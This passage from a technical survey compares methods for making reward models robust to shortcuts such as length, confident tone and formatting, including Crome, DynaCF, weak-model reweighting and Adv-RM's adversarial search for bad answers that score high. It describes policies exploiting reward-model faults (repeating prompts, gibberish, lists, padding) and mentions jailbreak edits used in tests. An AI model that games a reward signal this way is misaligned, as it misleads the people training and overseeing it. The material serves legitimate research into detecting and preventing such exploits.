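The tied pairs resemble RRM's but also include the rewritten answers. Making an answer less complete usually makes it shorter, so a pair meant to teach completeness also rewards length. Pairing the same two versions with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie is supposed to cancel this side effect. Gemini's style is less of a problem, because its text is preferred in the improved pairs and rejected in the degraded ones.

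Each of the two answers in a pair can be rewritten once for each of the five attributes, which gives up to ten rewrites per original pair. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else. In the global-warming example, the attempt to make the rejected answer more concise failed this check. A filter like RRM's then removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right, leaving about 3.5 times the original 60,000 examples.

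Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores in a pair, winner minus loser where there is a winner. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} -\log \sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1. The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Each tie adds 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points, so training pulls tied answers together. Anyone implementing this should note that the published formula has a minus sign in front of $\lambda$, which would push them apart and contradicts the paper's own explanation.

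The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, RRM and Crome on the same base model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the same original preference data.

| Test (accuracy or score, %) | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Correct answer shorter by at least 100 tokens | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
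| RewardBench 2, overall | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |

Crome has the best average on both benchmarks, but on the newer one it does worse than the ordinary model at mathematics and following precise instructions. The models in the table compare two answers and pick one. Most reinforcement learning needs a model that scores each answer separately, and in that version Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrinks to two percentage points (85.5% against 83.5%).

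The large gain on short correct answers may not show robustness to a bias that nobody named. Conciseness was one of the attributes in the global-warming example, so some training pairs penalize padding directly.

Another test, reWordBench, applies edits that should not affect which answer is better, such as typos, paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 edits, by 9.1 points on average. Nearly three quarters of the net gain comes from four of the edits, three of which add "jailbreak" text meant to bypass a model's safety training. On the edit that appends the losing program to the winning one, Crome scored 31.1 points lower than RRM.

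Policies trained by DPO also improved. Their length-adjusted win rate was 59.9% with Crome, 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the ordinary model. The policy trained with RRM wrote answers about 6% longer than the ordinary one. In the experiments of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, RRM had made answers much shorter, so its effect on length evidently depends on the data.

Harmful prompts succeed more often when a reward model selects from more answers, even with Crome. The earlier version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports that the success rate with Crome rises from 32.2% for the best of two answers to 39.4% for the best of 32. With RRM, it rises more, from 32.5% to 41.7%.

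Several experiments show what the gains depend on. When a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, wrote the attributes and rewrites, average RewardBench accuracy was 85.2%, still above RRM. Crome's reward models also beat the language models that produced their training data by 2 to 3 points, so they were not simply reproducing those models' judgments. Replacing the attributes with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice significantly reduced accuracy, so the gains do not come merely from having more pairs.

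The researchers also tried other ways of making ties, including having a language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one. Ties made this way did best on reWordBench, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The researchers prefer unrelated questions because they require no rewriting, and a rewrite meant to change only style can accidentally change content. But ties under unrelated questions have the weakness described for RRM. The researchers explain that such ties train a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. The model can therefore still reward them in every relevant answer.

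Crome's user has to choose a language model and trust its list of what makes an answer good. The more likely mistake is a sensible list that omits something, which the ablation with bad attributes does not test. If the list omits safety warnings, for example, none of the new pairs reward them. The reward model can still learn to value them from the original comparisons, but those make up less than a third of the training data.

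A mistaken attribute does more damage. If Gemini treats confident wording as part of clarity, every improvement in clarity teaches the reward model to prefer it. The researchers say that robustness to entirely new kinds of spurious feature is still an empirical question.

Even so, Crome is the best supported of these methods for a developer who can pay for several language-model calls per pair. Its attributes are written in plain words, so a person can read a sample and correct the instructions before training.

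### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on presentation

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds no new preference labels. Its rule is that an edit that keeps an answer's meaning should not change the preference. If such an edit does change it, the pair gets less weight in training.

Before training, a program makes edited versions of each chosen answer. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions. Let $m$ be the margin by which the chosen answer beats the rejected one, and $m_k$ the margin after edit $k$. The sensitivity $s$ and the weight $w$ of the pair are

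$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu \times \text{share of edits with } m_k < 0, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

The second term of $s$ is an extra penalty for edits that leave the rejected answer ahead. The training loss for the pair is $w$ times its usual Bradley-Terry loss.

In the egg example, the margin is 0.8. Suppose that removing bold type from the chosen answer lowers the margin to 0.6, and that replacing its confident phrases lowers it to −0.1, which flips the preference. The average change is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55, and half of the edits flip the preference. The paper does not report $\mu$, but if it is 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.65 and the weight is 0.35, which reduces the loss from 0.37 to 0.13.

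Smaller weights reduce a bias because they change which pairs dominate training. In the earlier example with correctness and tone, the confident answer won 85% of pairs and a confident tone added 1.73 points. Suppose the only edit removes confidence and there is no penalty for flips. Pairs that the hesitant answer won have nothing to edit, so they keep their full weight. The weight of pairs that the confident answer won falls to about 0.34 each, and the bonus for tone settles near 0.66 points, so the bias is smaller but not gone. Correctness still adds 1.10 points, so a correct but hesitant answer now beats a wrong but confident one. If tone had been the genuine feature, the same procedure would have suppressed a good signal.

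Liu, Miao and colleagues tested DynaCF on RM-Bench, a benchmark with a Hard split in which style favours the worse answer. On that split, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 41.3% to 50.0%, and an eight-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. These are clear gains, but random guessing would score 50%. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger. On RewardBench 2, the larger model's score barely changed, from 67.9% to 68.0%.

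The weights need to be recalculated as the model learns. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's RM-Bench accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Early on, a reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts, so its sensitivity does little to predict which pairs will later encourage them. Training on the edited answers as additional preference pairs also reduced accuracy slightly.

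The rule covers any edit that keeps the meaning, but the program makes only the edits that somebody wrote into it, so they are still a list of known biases. For chat and safety questions, the edits remove Markdown formatting, shorten long answers, neutralize confident or flattering phrases and delete repetition. Mathematics and code have their own rules. No edit removes a goblin, so a pair whose chosen answer won because it mentions one would keep its full weight. The gains on RM-Bench Hard also concern style, which the edits target.

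A user of DynaCF therefore has to specify the edits and a test of whether they preserve meaning. The test for chat answers requires at least 55% of the words to overlap, so a rewrite that drops a "not" can easily pass. If an edit removes something useful, such as headings in a long set of instructions, the method gives less weight to pairs in which that feature was rightly preferred. Free paraphrases by a language model would cover more features than fixed rules but would be more likely to change the content. In its present form, DynaCF suits a developer who already suspects particular presentation habits of causing bias and wants to keep the human labels as they are. It adds about 12% overhead to training and doesn't need a language model to write the edits.

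Ye and colleagues also present their method, PRISM, as a unified treatment of shortcuts, but it still needs a list. Their experiments measured length and variety of vocabulary with simple formulas and had GPT-4o rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Training then penalizes correlations between these measurements and the reward, and requires a wider margin between answers with similar measurements. The resulting model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 87.0% for the closest competing method, and its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. A feature missing from the list gets no penalty, and a wrong entry, such as helpfulness, can do harm because a good reward model's scores ought to correlate with it. PRISM is convenient once a developer has named the biases, because adding one takes only a formula or a rating instruction, with no rewritten answers.

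## Using a weak model to guess which training pairs rest on a shortcut

DynaCF finds suspect pairs by editing answers, which requires someone to write the edits. A *weak model*, which developers keep small or train only briefly, can flag suspect pairs without edits or a description of a good answer. If shortcuts are easier to learn than quality, a weak model that confidently picks the preferred answer may well have used a shortcut. Developers then give that pair less weight and train the real reward model mainly on pairs that the weak model got wrong or judged with low confidence.

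Almost all the evidence for this method comes from studies of classification tasks in 2020 and 2021. The method is easy to adapt to preference pairs in principle, but hardly anyone has tested it on them.

### Networks learn easy shortcuts first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits when 99% of the training images of each digit shared a colour. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased images. When they made colour the label and the digit the misleading clue, accuracy barely fell, from 100% to 99.97%. A misleading clue did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended feature. When colour was the misleading clue, the network first fitted the examples that agreed with it, while its loss on the others rose before it fell.

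Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, saw the same order in the language model BERT. They used MNLI, a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code number to 30% of the training examples, and in most of those the code matched the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples with a matching code and almost 0% on those with a misleading one.

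### The procedure and its results

Utama and colleagues turned this observation into a training method with four steps:

1. Train a copy of the main model on a small random subset of the data. For MNLI they used 2,000 of 392,000 examples and passed over them three times. Simply stopping an ordinary run early gave a model that was unsure of everything, while repeated passes over a small subset gave confident predictions.
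2. Run this weak model on the remaining examples, which it has not seen, and record the probability $p$ that it gives to each correct label.
3. Train the main model using these probabilities. *Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by $1-p$. A *product of experts* multiplies the two models' probabilities and updates only the main model, which then has little to gain on examples that the weak model already solves. *Confidence regularization* trains the main model to imitate a third, ordinarily trained model, with softer targets where $p$ is high.
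4. Anneal, meaning gradually reduce the weak model's influence. The method raises its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the suspect examples back some of their weight.

The main test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share their words but may differ in meaning, such as a cat catching a mouse and a mouse catching a cat. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Reweighting with annealing scored 69.7%, slightly above the 69.2% of an earlier method designed specifically to look for shared words, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples from 84.5% to 82.3%. Confidence regularization with annealing gained less on HANS (67.1%) but lost almost nothing on MNLI (84.3%).

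This was a strong result for 2020 because the weak model matched a hand-written description of the bias. The method also improved accuracy on four other inference datasets, by an average of 1.1 points with confidence regularization, while the version aimed at shared words lost accuracy on two of them.

In a second task, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. The test set, PAWS, again used pairs with many shared words. Reweighting raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 17.6 to 69.9 on questions with different meanings, but lowered it from 48.7 to 43.7 on questions with the same meaning. Shared words are partly a real sign of shared meaning, and the method discounted that too. When Utama and colleagues annealed the power to 0 by the end of training, the improvement on PAWS disappeared, so the main model could still pick up the shortcut late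 in training.

### What the other versions change

*Learning from Failure* trains the weak and main models together. The weak model uses a loss that emphasizes examples it already gets right, which reinforces what it learned early. Each example's weight for the main model is the weak model's loss divided by the sum of both models' losses. When 99.5% of the digits had their usual colour, accuracy on unbiased images rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. The method fails when the genuine feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, as Lin and colleagues' reversed dataset showed.

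*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler scheme. It trains an ordinary model briefly, lists the training examples the model gets wrong, repeats those examples many times in the dataset and trains again. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually indicated the answer. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. The list of errors had to stay largely fixed. Replacing it every 20 epochs (passes through the data) gave 72.1%, compared with 88.6% when it was replaced every 50. DynaCF's weights, by contrast, need regular updates. A likely reason for this difference is that a model's errors reveal a shortcut only while the model still relies on it, whereas DynaCF measures the reliance directly.

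*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh et al., 2020) makes the weak model smaller instead of giving it less data. The weak model has 4 million parameters and the main model has 110 million, and Sanh and colleagues combined them as a product of experts. They also read 1,000 training examples that the weak model had confidently got wrong. In 43% of them, it had treated a word such as "not" as a sign of contradiction, and in another 43% it had treated shared words as a sign of agreement. Researchers had already documented both biases, but the weak model was trained without any description of them. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS examples where shared words mislead, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on those where shared words give the right answer.

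Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, attach a small classifier to the third of the main model's twelve layers instead of using a separate network. They train the classifier and the main model together and add noise to the words the classifier relies on. They reduce an example's weight only if the classifier gives the right label a probability above 0.8. The main model reached 71.2% on HANS and 83.2% on MNLI. However, they tuned the settings on the challenge test sets, and Utama and colleagues did not, so the comparison favours Ghaddar and colleagues' method.

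### The same weights for preference pairs

A reward model has no classes to predict, but the Bradley-Terry formula already turns a pair into a probability. Let $m_w$ be the weak model's margin, its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The probability it gives to the recorded preference, and the resulting weight, are

$$p = \sigma(m_w), \qquad w = 1 - p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m_w}}$$

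The main reward model, with margin $m$, then minimizes $-w \log \sigma(m)$. In the product-of-experts version, multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling gives

$$\frac{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(m_w)}{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(m_w) + \sigma(-m)\,\sigma(-m_w)} = \sigma(m + m_w)$$

so the loss is $-\log \sigma(m + m_w)$. Sanh and colleagues analyse a loss of exactly this form for tasks with two classes. Annealing is simple here as well: raising the probabilities to the power $\alpha$ replaces $m_w$ with $\alpha m_w$.

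In a hypothetical example, an annotator compares three pairs of answers about how long to boil an egg. In the first pair, the annotator preferred a correct time to a blunt refusal. In the second, the annotator preferred a long, padded answer to a short one that gave the same time. In the third, the annotator meant to choose a correct time but clicked on the refusal. The weak model in this example has learned to take three points off refusals and three points off short answers.

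| Pair | Weak margin | Probability $p$ | Weight | Weight with $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and sound | +3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| Resting on a shortcut | +3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| Mislabelled | −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.917 |

The first two pairs get the same weight because the weight depends only on the weak model's margin. Using a threshold or a different power would not separate them. Telling them apart takes a judge who can see that refusing is a real fault and that padding adds nothing.

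The mislabelled pair counts 20 times as much as either of the others. Suppose 100 pairs each compare a correct time with a refusal, and annotators mislabelled five of them. Those five carry 51% of the total weight, so the reward model scores the refusal slightly higher.

Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers, and the log-odds that they prefer the first are $L$. Ordinary training gives the first answer a lead of $L$ points. If the weak model gives it a lead of $m_w$, reweighting gives choices of the first answer weight $1-\sigma(m_w)$ and choices of the second weight $\sigma(m_w)$. The log of the ratio of these weights is $-m_w$, so a flexible reward model with enough data learns a lead of $L - m_w$. The product of experts has the same solution, so both methods subtract whatever the weak model has learned.

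In the earlier example, ordinary training gave 1.10 points for correctness and 1.73 for a confident tone. Ideally, the weak model has learned only the tone bonus, so it removes exactly that bonus and leaves the 1.10 points for correctness. If it has learned only correctness, the reward model keeps the tone bonus and gives no points for correctness. If it has learned both, the reward model rewards neither. An overconfident weak model subtracts too much. If it gives confident answers a 95% chance of winning when the true rate is 85%, it subtracts 2.94 points instead of 1.73, and the reward model penalizes a confident tone by 1.21 points.

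### Choosing the settings

The subtraction makes the strength of the weak model the most important choice. Sanh and colleagues tried weak models of up to 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model learned to contradict the weak model. It scored 97% on the HANS examples where shared words mislead, 3% on those where they help, and 28% on ordinary MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%.

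Utama and colleagues decide how much to train the weak model using two rules that need only the training data. The weak model should get 60% to 70% of unseen examples right, and more than 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9. Neither rule suits preference pairs. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right, and a full reward model trained on noisy human data may reach only about 67%, so a weak model in the 60% to 70% range could have learned nearly everything the main model would. The second rule requires very confident predictions, which lead to over-correction whenever that confidence exceeds the weak model's actual accuracy. A developer would do better to calibrate the weak model on held-out pairs and check that it is clearly less accurate than an ordinary reward model.

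The developer also decides how strongly to reweight. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 subtracts only part of the weak model's margin. Sanh and colleagues tested another option, adding the ordinary loss back in. This raised accuracy on MNLI from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered it from 56.4% to 41.4% on the HANS examples where shared words mislead.

Ordinary validation data is a poor guide for tuning these settings because it contains the same shortcuts. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned their method for average accuracy, its accuracy on the worst group was 62.5% instead of 86.7% for bird photographs, and 40.6% instead of 81.1% for a task about hair colour. Tuned this way, the method did worse on these groups than ordinary training did. Good tuning needed labels for the background or the person's gender, so somebody had to have named the bias already, although 119 labelled bird photographs were enough.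 For a reward model without a list of biases, the closest substitute is a small set of pairs that a judge has relabelled for quality.

### Signs that the weights are doing harm

Amplified label noise is the easiest failure to detect, because a judge can reread a sample of the pairs with the highest weights and count the wrong labels. It is a real risk, since *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on the verdicts of language models. Even without wrong labels, the weights are imprecise. Only 19% of the bird photographs that *Just Train Twice* repeated came from the worst group, and on MNLI only 2% of the repeated examples did.

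The pairs with the lowest weights need checking too, because they may contain signals that are easy to learn but valid. A related method shows how much accuracy can fall when reweighting weakens such signals. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted about 74,500 preference pairs for a nine-billion-parameter reward model. They based the weights on estimates of how each pair affected the loss on RM-Bench, rather than on a weak model, so the benchmark had already specified the bias. Accuracy on the Hard split rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. But on safety prompts that deserve a real answer, accuracy in the Easy split, where the better answer also has the richer style, fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Preferring the longer answer was right in those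 pairs, and the reweighting weakened that valid preference along with the bias towards length.

The weak model can miss rare or subtle biases. If the word "goblin" appears in one pair in a thousand, a random subset of 2,000 pairs contains about two examples, and the weak model will probably learn nothing from them. Its margin then includes no bonus for "goblin" to subtract, so the main reward model can still learn one from the full dataset. The weak model also misses biases that only a large network can detect, such as a preference for one language model's style. The method can fail, too, when a shortcut is very reliable. When Sanh and colleagues planted a code that matched nearly every label, the product of experts failed because too few counterexamples remained.

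### Tests on reward models

The only direct test on a reward model concerns length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a main reward model of seven billion parameters together with a weak one of 560 million as a product of experts. They added random noise to the weak model's input so that little except length would remain, and discarded the weak model after training. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers about 15% shorter than one trained with an ordinary one. People preferred its answers 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

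This is encouraging for length bias, but the researchers chose that bias in advance, designed the noise to expose it, and measured no other. Accuracy on held-out preferences rose by at most 0.6 points, from 66.9% to 67.5%. In the same comparison, the weak model alone reached about 66.6%. The longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, so the weak model had probably learned more than length.

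No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a weak model to weight a reward model's training pairs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers the weight of a pair when the chosen answer looks biased, but it relies on a separate bias score. The classification results can't substitute for a test on reward models because those tasks had mostly reliable labels and a shortcut that the researchers could test for, and their language models were tiny by current standards.

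Experiments on training policies directly with DPO support the opposite advice. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a preference dataset and used them to score the other half, much as Utama and colleagues did. They then kept only the easy half of the pairs. With one seven-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 15.1% to 27.1%. Wrong labels did not seem to be the main problem with the hard pairs, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, defined a hard pair as one whose two answers had similar ratings. They too found that hard pairs hurt DPO, although policies could still learn from them by imitating the preferred answer.

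These results make it risky to assume that a reward model will benefit from concentrating on hard pairs, but they do not refute the weak-model method. DPO is a different training procedure, and Gao and colleagues used full-sized models. Pairs were hard for these models for reasons other than a missing shortcut. Their policies also tended to write longer answers, as expected if many easy pairs reward length. Until the method is tested directly, it is safer to use a weak model to select pairs for a judge to reread, since the judge can tell a wrong label from a real exception to a shortcut.

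## Searching for bad responses that score high

Reweighting can use only the answers that people have already compared. A policy in training soon writes answers unlike any of those, and it may find exploits that no pair in the data would reveal. To find such exploits before the policy does, a developer can have a language model write answers that the reward model overrates. This search doesn't require a list of biases, but it does require some way to tell when a high-scoring answer is bad, since most high scores are accurate.

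Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, uses a second reward model to find bad responses that score high. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses a policy that has learned to write bad responses. Both methods return example responses but don't describe the bias behind them.

### Playing two reward models against each other

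Adv-RM trains a language model by reinforcement learning, as if it were an ordinary policy, but with an unusual reward. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under test and $R_2$ the score from a second one, both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $T(x)$ be the average $R_1$ of ordinary answers to prompt $x$. The search policy then earns

$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x) \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

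The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. The penalty $C$ has to be large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The paper lists $C$ as −25, but the formula subtracts $C$, so an implementation should use +25.

Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg, with $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0.

| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Gap | Search reward |
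|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and unusually thorough | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 |
| Repeats the question | 0.8 | −0.9 | 1.7 | 9.8 |
| Random words | −1.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 | −26.5 |

A search that simply maximized the gap would choose the thorough answer, even though both reward models score it above average and their scores differ only in how far above. Multiplying $R_2$ by ten makes a low score from the second model essential, so the search chooses the answer that repeats the question. Without the threshold, the random words would get 28.5 points and be chosen instead. They would be useless to a developer because the model under test already scores them low.

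After training, a filter keeps only the answers that pass the threshold and whose $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If the values for ordinary answers follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of them pass the second test.

The researchers tested each part of the method in a simulation with a gold reward model. They counted an answer as a success if it scored above the average ordinary answer on the target model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below it on the gold model. The full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold.

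For comparison, they also trained an ordinary policy against the target model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. On test prompts, this policy succeeded by the same standard only 1.3% of the time, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. It often still wrote good answers, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Ordinary training is therefore a slow way to expose a reward model's faults.

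### When disagreement means a bad answer

A simple decomposition explains why the weights matter so much. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that reward models share from the errors that are particular to each. Write $q$ for an answer's true quality, $c$ for the shared error, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ for each model's own error. Leaving aside constants that depend only on the prompt,

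$$R_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad R_2 = q + c + u_2$$

The plain difference $R_1 - R_2$ equals $u_1 - u_2$. Quality cancels out, so a search with equal weights has no particular reason to find bad answers, which fits its 16.4% success rate. With unequal weights,

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

When $\lambda$ is 10, the search policy gains nine points for every point of quality that an answer loses. The threshold then filters out bad answers unless the target model's errors raise their scores above the average. The last term can cause false alarms, because the policy also gains points for answers that the second model underrates. A good answer can pass the filter if the second model scores it very low.

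In the simulation, the researchers measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicted the gold reward. The models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the answers that Adv-RM found. Squaring these correlations shows that disagreement accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in gold reward among ordinary answers and 49% among Adv-RM's. The target model's scores were similar for both sets, so they don't explain the difference. The paper uses one symbol for both the plain spread of the scores and the weighted difference, so it isn't clear which of them the correlations describe.

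This is probably because small and large disagreements have different causes. Both models were trained on many examples like the ordinary answers, and their small disagreements on these are mostly chance. A very large gap means at least one model is badly wrong. When the answer is also unlike anything in the training data, the model that scored it high is usually the wrong one. Part of the contrast may also be statistical, since a correlation tends to be stronger when the measurements cover a wider range.

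Disagreement is therefore useful for flagging extreme cases but is a poor routine measure of quality. Some developers subtract it from the reward throughout policy training, which mostly adds noise for ordinary answers. Afrin and Shihab cite a similar finding by Gleave and Irving (2022) that using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

Two reward models tend to disagree more if they were built from different pretraining runs. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But as a policy trained against one of them, they increasingly disagreed about how to rank its answers, and models from different pretraining runs agreed much less than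 models from the same run. More than half the time, two reward models from different runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best.

A second reward model is a more useful check on the first if it comes from a different pretraining run and, preferably, was trained on different preference data as well. The two models in the Adv-RM simulation shared both, so they were close to the least independent pair possible.

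### Faults in three large reward models

The researchers also ran Adv-RM on three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method and reward model, without knowing which method had produced which answer. The language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B judged answers to 128 prompts. A search succeeded on a pair if the reward model scored the found answer higher and the judge preferred the other one.

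| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different fault. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one overrated answers without punctuation. Nobody had to suspect any of these faults in advance. Some exploits transferred weakly between the Skywork model and the others, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models, even though one company made both. Developers therefore probably need to search their own model instead of reusing the answers another team found.

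Llama 405B and the human judges agreed closely on the Skywork model, but on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the faults and people confirmed 83%. The researchers suggest that the answers found by the search may mislead model judges as well as reward models. The scoring rule may also have contributed. A model judge saw each pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times, so an inconsistent judge lowers the success rate without favouring the bad answer.

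DeepSeek-R1 stayed within 12 points of the human figure for all three reward models, but it could also overcount successes. When the researchers attacked the Skywork model by replacing words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 judged the attack successful in 56% of cases, while people did so in 20%. Anyone who plans to rely on a model judge should first have people check its verdicts on a sample of the answers the search found for the reward model being tested.

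### Adding the found answers to the training data

Each answer the search finds becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The chosen half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target model scores above its average for that prompt. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They then repeat the search on the new model, add what it finds and train again. They stop after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeds, though this does not prove that no high-scoring bad answers remain.

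Using the target model to pick the chosen answers is convenient, but the new pairs may reinforce one of the model's biases while they remove another. If the model overrates a confident tone, for example, the chosen answers will sound more confident than average. Having an independent judge choose among ordinary answers would avoid this.

The researchers tested the repair by training policies against eight-billion-parameter reward models. With the repaired reward model, a policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. This test is the best evidence for Adv-RM because it optimizes a policy heavily against the reward model and scores the results with judges that were not used in the repair. Training was also more stable than with RRM, and developers can combine the two methods.

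The gain is mainly in stability. In the simulation, the peak gold reward that a policy reached rose only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the researchers had used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to keep.

Policies did best with about 1,000 added pairs and worse with more. The researchers suspect that the answers the search finds are too alike, so a reward model trained on many of them overfits. That would be unsurprising, since reinforcement learning tends to repeat whichever exploit scores highest. A developer who wants more pairs should probably run several searches from different starting points rather than collect more answers from one.

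The full procedure, including final policy training, took 672 hours on A100 GPUs, compared with 224 for ordinary training. An ordinary run takes 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each search takes as long as training a policy, so the 672 hours cover two searches, three reward models and one final policy. This total excludes the second reward model, so a developer who doesn't already have one should expect to need somewhat more time.

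Adv-RM's repair may also protect against fewer kinds of attack than the results suggest. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that nobody had tested the repaired models against standard attacks. When they trained a reward model against one word-swapping method, that method's success rate fell from 95.3% to 68.3%. Another word-swapping method's success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although it needed more swaps than before. Training against several kinds of edit at once generally gave the broadest protection.

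### Biases that both reward models share

Adv-RM cannot detect a bias that its two reward models share. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss a bad answer if every reward model rates it highly. The formula makes this worse by training the search policy to avoid the shared bias. Suppose both models add half a point for a confident tone. Once an answer is above the threshold, sounding confident raises $R_1$ by 0.5 and $\lambda R_2$ by 5, so the search policy loses 4.5 points.

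No cleverer way of combining the scores would fix this. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores from any number of reward models cannot reveal a shared error, and the proof takes one line. Add any amount $h$ to an answer's quality and subtract the same amount from the shared error. Every score stays the same:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

Two reward models that each add half a point for confidence give the same scores as two unbiased models would if confidence really made answers half a point better. As with pooled preference data, telling these cases apart requires outside information.

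Averaging reward models has the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that a policy trained on the average of many reward models converges to whatever their shared bias favours.

 The paper, from 2026, offers this result as an explanation for what Eisenstein and colleagues had seen in practice.

Researchers averaged the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs. In one summarization test, the average chose summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, against 85.3% for a single reward model, so averaging removed some errors. But policies trained on the average still found exploits that all five models rewarded, despite their separate pretraining. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but the trained policy wrote lists roughly half the time. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy,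 in which case they became shorter and left out numbers.

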